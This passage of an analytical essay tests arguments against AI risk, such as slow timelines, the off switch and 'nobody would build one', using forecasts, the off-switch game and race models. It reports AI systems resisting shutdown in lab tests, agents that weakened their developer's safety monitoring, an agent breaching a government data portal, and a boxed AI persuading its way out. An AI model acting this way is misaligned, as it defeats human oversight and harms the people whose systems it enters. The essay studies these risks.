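There is little sign that the public knew something the researchers did not. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious than the rest, at 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068. The public's 54% for 2028 is also close to the 50% people say when they have no idea. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The public's forecast will score 0.46² ≈ 0.21 if high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2028, and 0.54² ≈ 0.29 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

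No such machine exists as of December 2026, so the public's date may prove too early, but many people who follow the field closely already think the researchers' dates look too late.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence are hard to score because it has not arrived. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, give quicker results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, the best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues described the test in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with the help of software tools.

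In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, so he has a side in this debate, but he includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

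Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd thinks that when these leaders promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The public's poor forecasts are another reason not to credit it with special insight in 2018.

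Forecasters underestimated more than benchmark results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of the year. It did so in April.

Mathematics surprised people most. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd cites a follow-up survey from December 2024 that put the date at about 2054. The 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were more optimistic, with a median estimate of a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to,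 by 2040. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. By his account, AI solved one in September 2026, with OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations. The Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, was proved two months later.

He attributes his early errors to two habits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed amount each time when they were actually multiplying. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every few months reaches 32% after four doublings, but someone who expects it to gain two points each time would predict 10%.

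Todd's comparison covers only a year and a half of unusually fast progress and includes little about jobs. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The comparison is still strong evidence against Ng's version of the argument, because such progress is incompatible with a timescale of hundreds of years. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected that in 2027 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They may be wrong, as forecasters of imminent breakthroughs often have been, and predictions of when superintelligence will arrive remain untested. But the premise that AI was too far off for its control to matter has failed.

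### Would anyone notice in time?

Etzioni was more careful than Ng about when to start worrying. In 2020 he proposed watching for "canaries", developments that would show AI was closer than people thought. Without them, he said, the danger was still hypothetical, "Decades, maybe even centuries out." The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists his canaries as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, limited versions of the Turing test, and programs that formulate their own learning problems.

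Naming these signs in advance improves the argument, because it makes clear what would count against it. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, written the same year, agrees that some of the signs would mean human-level AI was near, but asks why anyone should wait until then to begin work that might take many years. It compares this to a government funding pandemic preparation only after an outbreak has started to spread.

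The other weakness is that people can look at a canary and miss the warning. One of Etzioni's limited Turing tests was the Winograd schema, a puzzle that takes some common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A reader commenting on the *Response* noted that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had already raised the best score from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. Etzioni called the behaviour of its 2020 successor, GPT-3, impressive, but he compared the excitement to hopes that had come to nothing in earlier decades and thought the model "just so far short" of true intelligence.

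He was right about GPT-3. But the chatbots and agents of 2026 descend from that line of models, so the hint of a design that LeCun asked for in October 2019 had probably been published eight months earlier. He could still say that language models will never lead to superintelligence, and nobody can yet prove him wrong. But his argument depended on experts recognising the path when they saw it, and in 2019 the experts who answered for a second time were moving their dates later.

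The canary that interested Etzioni most was a program that formulates its own learning problems. He thought people did everything in machine learning except the final step. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Some of that acceleration could come from AI writing code for experiments that people design, so the estimate does not quite show that AI now formulates its own learning problems.

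### What stayed slow, and what people did with the time

The sceptics were right about robots. The Next Web's article also quotes Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis, who wrote in 2019 that robots "struggle to turn doorknobs". Seven years later, few homes have a robot that does much more than clean the floor. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected it to take 17 years before a machine could wire a new house, and 22 before one could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Machines were proving such theorems in less than three years, but electricians still wire houses. Anyone who used robots to judge how soon capable AI would arrive would have felt safe for much too long.

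There was some time to prepare, though less than most people expected, and the surveys suggest that people did not make full use of it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that nearly half of researchers wanted more safety research, while 11% thought the field gave safety too much priority. In 2023 Grace and colleagues again found broad agreement that safety research deserved higher priority. These answers are weak evidence, since people seldom say that a worthy cause has enough money, and safety research did grow in those years.

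The more recent survey answers are harder to discount. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reports that foreign policy experts disagreed on almost everything except that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People who thought they had prepared in time would have little reason to want a slowdown. The premise that we would see capable AI coming and be ready has partly held. The signs were public for years before 2026, but most experts misread them, and much of the preparation is still to be done.

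## "We can always switch it off"

Even someone who thinks preparations for capable AI are running late can argue that people could still cut its power. A computer stops running without electricity, however clever its program and whatever its goal. People would not have to understand the machine, predict its behavior or agree on what goals it should have. If the off switch is reliable, humans stay in control even when every other reason for confidence fails.

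Turing (1951) discussed switching machines off in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that BBC radio broadcast on 15 May of that year. He imagined machines that think better than people do, and thought that even if people kept them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He expressed doubt about the switch only in the words "even if", and gave no reason why it might fail. In another lecture from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

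By 2016 people were joking about the off switch to lighten the subject. Barack Obama, then US president, discussed AI with Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab in an interview that *Wired* published online on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. Ito thought that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama replied, laughing, that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", ready to pull it when they see the thing about to happen. In a TED talk the same year, the IBM software engineer Grady Booch asked his audience not to tell Siri, but "we can always unplug them". Schmidt's remark about simply turning the computers off also dates from 2016. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, Helen Greiner, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, said that if a Roomba "gets uppity,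 you just give it a whack".

### Who shovels the coal?

Bill Nye, an engineer who became a television science educator, made the argument more seriously. In a video for Big Think, he said that if people can build a computer smart enough to decide to kill them, they can unplug it, because "we still control electricity". In *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, an episode of astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's programme StarTalk, he added that generating electricity takes human labour, since "somebody is literally or in a sense shoveling the coal". On this argument, a machine that attacked people would threaten its own power supply.

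Tyson was not so sure. Raw Story reports that in another exchange on the programme, he told Nye the machines would control the grid. When Nye asked who was going to shovel the coal, Tyson answered, "They will!"

Nye's premise that AI depends on electricity supplied by people has held so far. Robots in 2026 are much too clumsy to mine coal, repair a turbine or replace a failed transformer without people. But hardly anyone does this work specifically for AI. People keep power stations running for hospitals, refrigerators and street lights, and most data centres draw on the same grid. An AI with a reason to keep running would only need to stop people from disconnecting its building, or to run in several buildings at once. It wouldn't have to operate a power station.

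### Tyson changes his mind

Tyson, who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York, is a well-documented case of someone who argued that we could switch AI off and later gave up that argument. His record differs a little from the usual story that he had never thought about the objection to it.

The episode with Nye, broadcast on 22 March 2015, featured an interview in which Musk called artificial superintelligence perhaps more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *Sunday*, a preview on the programme's website, Simons (2015) warned listeners that nobody in the studio shared those fears. When Nye asked what would happen if you unplugged the machine, somebody pointed out that this assumes "it would let you unplug it". A little later, somebody agreed with Nye and said that at some point "you just unplug the dude".

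The StarTalk transcript does not label its speakers. Motherboard's report at the time attributes the objection to Tyson, who was passing on a worry of people like Musk. Either he or his co-host, the comedian Chuck Nice, said the line about unplugging the dude. The 2015 episode therefore shows that Tyson already knew the standard reply to the argument, but not that he made the argument himself. Nye thought that preventing a machine from guarding its own plug "seems like a solvable problem", and the conversation moved on.

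The evidence from 13 February 2018 is much clearer, because Tyson described his own view. At the end of the American Museum of Natural History debate, he told the audience that he had recently said in public that he did not fear AI. If it got out of hand, he would "just unplug it" or shoot it. Then he heard a guest on Sam Harris's podcast say that a powerful AI shut in a box gets out every time. Tyson wondered how, and decided that a machine that understood his feelings and wants could persuade him to let it out. He compared himself to a chimpanzee that has sworn not to enter a room and then sees someone throw in a banana.

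The guest's "every time" was an exaggeration, since nobody has had a superintelligence to put in a box. Between 2015 and 2018, the weak point in the plan to switch an AI off moved from the plug, which an engineer might protect, to the person standing next to it.

 

By March 2026 he wanted a ban on superintelligence. Closing that year's debate, which appears in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), he said that people had absorbed one advance in AI after another, from chess programs to satellite navigation, and would absorb many more. But of superintelligence he said, "That branch of AI is lethal," and "no one should build it", and he called for everyone to agree to that by treaty. His model was the Cold War, when the prospect of mutual destruction led governments to negotiate. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* notes that he does not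 usually call for global bans.

Tyson has no special expertise in AI, so his change of mind is weak evidence about the technology. But someone who still expects to be able to unplug an AI has little reason to support a treaty against building it.

### When a machine would leave its switch alone

Russell objects to relying on an off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Staying on is an instrumental goal even for a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee, so it has a reason to keep people from switching it off, even without fear or a built-in survival instinct. The objection does not apply to a Roomba, which cannot represent the fact that it has a switch.

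Russell and three colleagues also looked for a solution in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which describes a robot that is considering an action but does not know how good it would be for the person it works for. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's score is whatever the person gains or loses, and being off scores 0.

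Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If the robot waits, and the person never makes a mistake, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Because the person knows something the robot doesn't, the robot does better by letting the person decide whether to switch it off, and nobody has to force it to defer.

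Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the person gets it wrong, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 7.9, still more than the 7 from acting without permission. Once *e* passes 2/11, or about 18%, the robot does better by acting. That threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is.

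| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure will tolerate an error rate of only 2%, and few people are that reliable. If its confidence is justified, little is lost, since the person's interference would do more harm than good. But a robot that is very sure and wrong will make the same calculation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018), which examines the approach behind the game, showed that a robot may ignore a shutdown command if its designers made a mistake about what people might want.

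The game also assumes that the robot is trying to get the person what they want, which is much of what anyone would hope to achieve. Developers cannot write that aim directly into today's models. They train a model on text, tasks and feedback, then see how it behaves. Some models have sometimes resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a rational machine can have a reason to accept an off switch, but nobody has shown that commercial models have that reason.

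### What a working off switch needs

The off switch worked well in 2016, the year of Obama's joke. That March, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users soon had it posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. Everybody could see the problem, Microsoft could act without asking anyone, Tay ran only on the company's machines, and nobody depended on it. An off switch needs all four conditions, and they are much harder to meet in 2026.

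People can switch a system off in time only if someone notices the problem soon enough. An early warning came from finance, which the computer scientist Michael Wellman described at the 2018 American Museum of Natural History debate as one of the first areas where autonomous programs were really at work. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff knew that something was wrong, but not what. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, they removed new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made the losses worse.

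AI agents can also act faster than people can follow, and their mistakes are often less obvious than a stream of bad trades. *Information Age* reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. A month earlier, ABC News had reported OpenAI's account of agents that weakened the company's own safety monitoring. An off switch only helps if someone is checking what the agent does. If the person in the off-switch game examines only one proposal in ten and lets the rest through, waiting is worth 7.2 instead of 9, barely more than having no switch.

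Schmidt answered at the 2026 American Museum of Natural History debate that AI will control AI. With so many agents at work, that may be the only practical way to monitor them, but the person deciding whether to switch one off then depends on another AI's report about it.

The person who notices also needs the authority to act. A developer can stop a model that runs on its own computers, and this part of the argument has held up well. Outsiders have much less power. The Australian government could close its portal but not switch off OpenAI's agent. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

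Schmidt described a better arrangement for weapons. A Pentagon advisory board on which he and Tyson had served recommended that any automated use of lethal force have a human overseer and limits in time and space. A system that stops after an hour unless somebody renews it is safer than one that runs until somebody objects, because it will stop even if nobody is paying attention.

The argument has plainly failed for downloaded copies of models. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. Later that month Italy's data protection authority moved against DeepSeek's chatbot service over its handling of personal data. The authority could restrict the service, but neither it nor DeepSeek could recall the downloaded files. The best openly released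 models in 2026 are only some months behind the best closed ones.

The off-switch argument is partly defensible. The largest models need racks of expensive chips, so most people who download one cannot run it at full size, and a government could still find and disconnect a big data centre. That would slow a dangerous model down, but it would not remove every copy. People did not manage to remove every copy of Stuxnet, a computer worm with virtually no intelligence that Motherboard used as its example in 2015. Its makers apparently designed it to damage Iranian uranium plants, and it spread far beyond them.

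### The cost of stopping

Even if an off switch works, people may depend on the system too much to use it. Nye told his Big Think audience that if we unplug automated airport trains or the software that controls sewer valves, "the thing will stop". But that would also strand passengers and leave sewage with nowhere to go. Motherboard raised the same problem in 2015, saying that the only way to stop a runaway program might be to pull the plug on computers that we need, "and then where are we?"

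More than a billion people now use AI, but switching off a single model still causes little disruption, because another can usually take its place. Companies retire models all the time, and Schmidt put a model's lifetime at three or four months. Even so, users can resist a model's retirement. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days, though the model itself had done nothing to prevent its removal.

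Stopping a whole service is more disruptive, though how much depends on when it happens. After Italy's regulator objected to ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, and that use of tools for getting around such blocks increased. The country coped easily, partly because ChatGPT was four months old and partly because some people got around the block. Companies have since built AI into customer service, programming and much else, so a sudden stop in 2026 would be more disruptive.

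Switching AI off would hurt most where people have lost the skills to do without it. At the 2018 American Museum of Natural History debate, an audience member worried that satellite navigation was weakening people's sense of direction. John Giannandrea, who then led Google's work on AI, asked how many people in the room could use a sextant, and counted one or two. He did not think losing that skill was a disaster, and for sextants he was right. Tyson recalled a 1970s film with four people in an airliner's cockpit, and said that some modern aircraft barely need one. An airline that had to switch off its automation tomorrow would need the other three again, though nobody wants them back now.

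Another member of that audience asked whether pulling the plug on a fully intelligent machine would be murder. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark replied that the police may use force against a person who is trying to kill someone. His answer covers an emergency but not a machine that is merely under suspicion, and people who believe such a machine can suffer may hesitate for longer than is safe.

### "People have stopped every one so far"

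Defenders of the off switch can argue that it should have failed by now if it were as unreliable as its critics think. AI agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026, and people stopped every publicly known incident without having to bomb a data centre.

This is real evidence against the view that people could not recover from the first misbehaving agent. But the public record includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how often harmful behavior goes unnoticed. An incident can also end because the agent has finished what it was doing, rather than because someone switched it off. And stopping an agent does not recover the data it has already taken.

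The number of cases is also small. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. Suppose people ended all 19, with the same independent chance of failing each time. If that chance were 15%, they would still succeed all 19 times about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05). So 19 successes make a failure rate well above 15% unlikely, but they are quite compatible with a rate of 5%, which would be far too high for a last resort.

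As far as anyone can tell, these agents were also not trying very hard to stay on. The record shows that people can stop systems that do not seriously resist, once they have noticed them. Nearly all the AI in use today falls into this group. The premise that we can always switch AI off has held for services that one company runs on its own machines, but not for models that thousands of people have downloaded. It remains untested for a superintelligence with a reason to stay on.

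## "We would never allow a dangerous machine"

In 2018 Pinker argued that people could simply decline to build a dangerous machine. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he granted that anyone can imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof. He answered, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: Don't build one." He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work.

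Everyone in this debate agrees with the advice "Don't build one", but it gives grounds for confidence only if people will follow it. Pinker defended the prediction that they will at more length in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for a collection about Wiener's work. He argued that laws, norms and institutions decide what a society does with its technology, and that prophets of doom ignore them. His best example is that rich democracies have long been able to put government-monitored cameras in every bar and bedroom, but they haven't, because their citizens would not tolerate it. He also thought that an AI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people worked to give it control of the physical world.

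The argument contains three predictions: nobody would build such a machine, nobody would hand it power, and governments would stop any threat that arose anyway. It is stronger than it looks, because people are safe if any one of the three comes true. If the predictions were independent and each had an even chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in eight. But they are probably not independent, because a company, an army and a legislature may all accept the risk out of fear that a rival will get ahead.

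### Nobody would build one

Pinker was wrong about the projects when he wrote that. A survey published in November 2017 had counted 45 projects to build AGI, most of them small but including DeepMind and OpenAI. Its author was Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, one of the institutes that Pinker's article lists as looking for new threats. In April 2018, while the magazine's spring issue was current, OpenAI published a charter saying it would try to build AGI directly.

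Pinker expected no such projects for two reasons. The first was that the concept of AGI is "barely coherent", which resembles Kelly's point that intelligence has no single scale. But the vagueness of the concept has not stopped people from trying to build AGI. The second was that AGI would be "commercially dubious". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest public share sale ever, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors may be wrong about what AGI will earn, but they are clearly willing to fund attempts to build it.

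In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was beginning to aim for superintelligence, and later that year Meta set up a division with that word in its name. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

Pinker probably saw little to forbid because he did not expect the machines to improve much. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes this complaint in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He recalls that in 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome GPT-3's trouble with very simple sums, but GPT-4 did.

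A defender can reply that these companies all want to build something useful and safe, not a Doomsday Computer, so in the narrowest sense people have followed Pinker's advice. But those who warned about AI mostly feared that a company would build a very capable machine and be mistaken about how safe it was. Hardly any of them expected a company to build a malevolent machine on purpose. If "dangerous" covers only machines that their own builders consider catastrophic, the prediction becomes almost impossible to refute, like the premise about human failings that Swoboda and colleagues examined.

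Pinker now accuses one company of something close to what he once thought nobody was doing. He is the first signatory of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026. The signers object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They are a mixed group, and Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that one of them is a leading advocate of faster AI development who goes by the pseudonym Beff Jezos.

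Pinker still doubted AI doom when he signed the statement. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published two months earlier, he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Days after the statement appeared, he published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which separates AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom, which he doubts. The two positions are compatible, since a company can be reckless without being about to end the world. But he can no longer be reassured by a lack of projects to build general AI. The prediction that nobody would build it was wrong about what companies would attempt. It remains untested whether anyone would finish a machine that they themselves expected to be catastrophic.

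### A company promises to stop

For more than two years, Anthropic had a written commitment to something like "don't build a dangerous machine." Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised certain steps if its models became capable of certain kinds of harm. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

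On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that the levels had proved ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not good enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be more informative, but more powerful models are available by the time a trial finishes.

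Anthropic's second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous level would persuade them to act. Its third reason was that one company could not provide some of the safeguards by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help.

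Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this as a "collective action problem". If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected to face that choice, though it concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

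That goes too far, because some commitments remain. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Its reasoning there may well be right, since a careful developer that stops could leave the field to worse ones. But Pinker's prediction depended on companies holding back even when it hurts them, and Anthropic, the company best known for promising to do so, has explained why it would not pause in such a race.

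A voluntary policy is also easy to change. Anthropic issued three further versions between April and the end of May.

### Why a developer that wants to slow down may race

Two developers can end up racing even if neither wants to. Suppose A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. In each pair of numbers, A's comes first, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
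|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers like mutual restraint best. Each likes being overtaken least, because it then has neither safety nor influence. Let *p* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A. Racing is worth

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

A does better by holding back only if 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, so *p*, the chance that B holds back, must be above two thirds. If A thinks that chance is 60%, A races. If B reasons the same way about A, both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 4. More rivals make the problem worse. If A has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the two thirds A needs.

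One way to prevent a race is to raise *p*, for instance by letting inspectors into both companies so that each can see what the other is doing. Another is to penalize racing by law. With a penalty of 3 points, A gets 0 from racing alone and −1 if both race, so A does better by holding back, whatever B does.

The example optimistically assumes that nobody wants to win. If racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, A would race even if it were certain B would hold back. Inspectors alone would then be useless, but the penalty would still work, because it would reduce the value of racing alone to 2. Nobody outside the companies knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, but a valuation of $1.5 trillion suggests that winning is worth a lot.

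The July statement suggests that many insiders think they are in the situation shown in the first table. Its signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) covered the statement on the day of its release. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. In a personal comment beneath the text, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop alone.

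Some people think a careful developer should race. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the responsible companies go as fast as they can, use their lead to make their systems safer, and release them only when careless rivals are about to catch up. Buterin objects that this amounts to the openly nationalist case for racing, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". If both players in the table believe that about themselves, they both race.

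Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, acknowledges that Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause. The two disagree about people who work on AI while there is no pause. Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Amodei denies that Anthropic, his company, is racing in Buterin's sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that it tries to set an example for others to copy, not to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. But he admits that the example works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

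Pinker's article gives a more hopeful precedent. He notes that the world has cut its nuclear arsenal by 85%, which shows that rivals can agree to step back from a dangerous technology. But they built the arsenal first, when everyone knew what the weapons could do. The precedent supports the idea that rivals can show restraint after surviving an arms race, but it gives little reason to expect them not to start one.

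### Nobody would hand it power

A capable machine would do little harm if nobody connected it to anything. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. According to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), a Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things on its own initiative, through the accounts its user connects. In October, CNA reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's rival product, in a month and a half.

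Nobody tricked these customers into signing up. Both products came out after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and customers chose them because an assistant that can act is more useful than one that can only talk. Each customer gave up very little control and can take it back by disconnecting an account. The combined risk is harder to judge, because ten million people who use the same model may all be exposed to the same fault on the same day, while the mistakes of ten million human assistants would mostly differ.

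Armies have delegated more serious work to AI. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Many people can check targets at the same time, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

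Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Whatever the investigation finds, his answer matters for Pinker's argument, because the head of an AI company is in no position to forbid a dangerous use of its model if he does not know what an army is doing with it.

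Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that Claude would not run autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

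The government may have refused the restriction because it wanted no supplier to have a veto over it, not because it planned to do what the restriction forbade. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide such things. Still, Pinker had relied on democratic governments being unwilling to watch everybody, and when a supplier proposed putting that into writing, the government penalised the supplier. One court objected and another did not, so the institutions he trusted disagreed with one another.

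In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing over power to AI on a larger scale. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will let superintelligent AI make important decisions, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

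Amodei's distinction is sound, and by it nobody has handed over power. No government has put an AI in charge, and the heads of the big companies all say publicly that none should. But sorting email and proposing targets are also tasks, and people can hand over a lot of power one task at a time without deciding to. In 2018 Pinker had in mind people giving a machine "control of vast portions of the engineered world", which has not happened. The prediction has partly held, since people have refused AI formal authority but have given it practical access as soon as it was useful.

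### Governments would step in

American states have passed the most specific laws so far. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements for companies that develop the most advanced models.

| Law | In force from | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
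| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York's law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. For the two developers in the table, a penalty of that size would be far less than 3 points, and the law does not penalize racing. A company can build whatever it likes and still meet all the duties listed here, as long as it publishes its plans and reports what goes wrong.

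SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also based partly on the companies' voluntary frameworks, according to both GovAI and Anthropic. That made the laws easier to pass and to obey. But a duty to publish a framework does not determine what it must contain, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause in the second month after SB 53 took effect.

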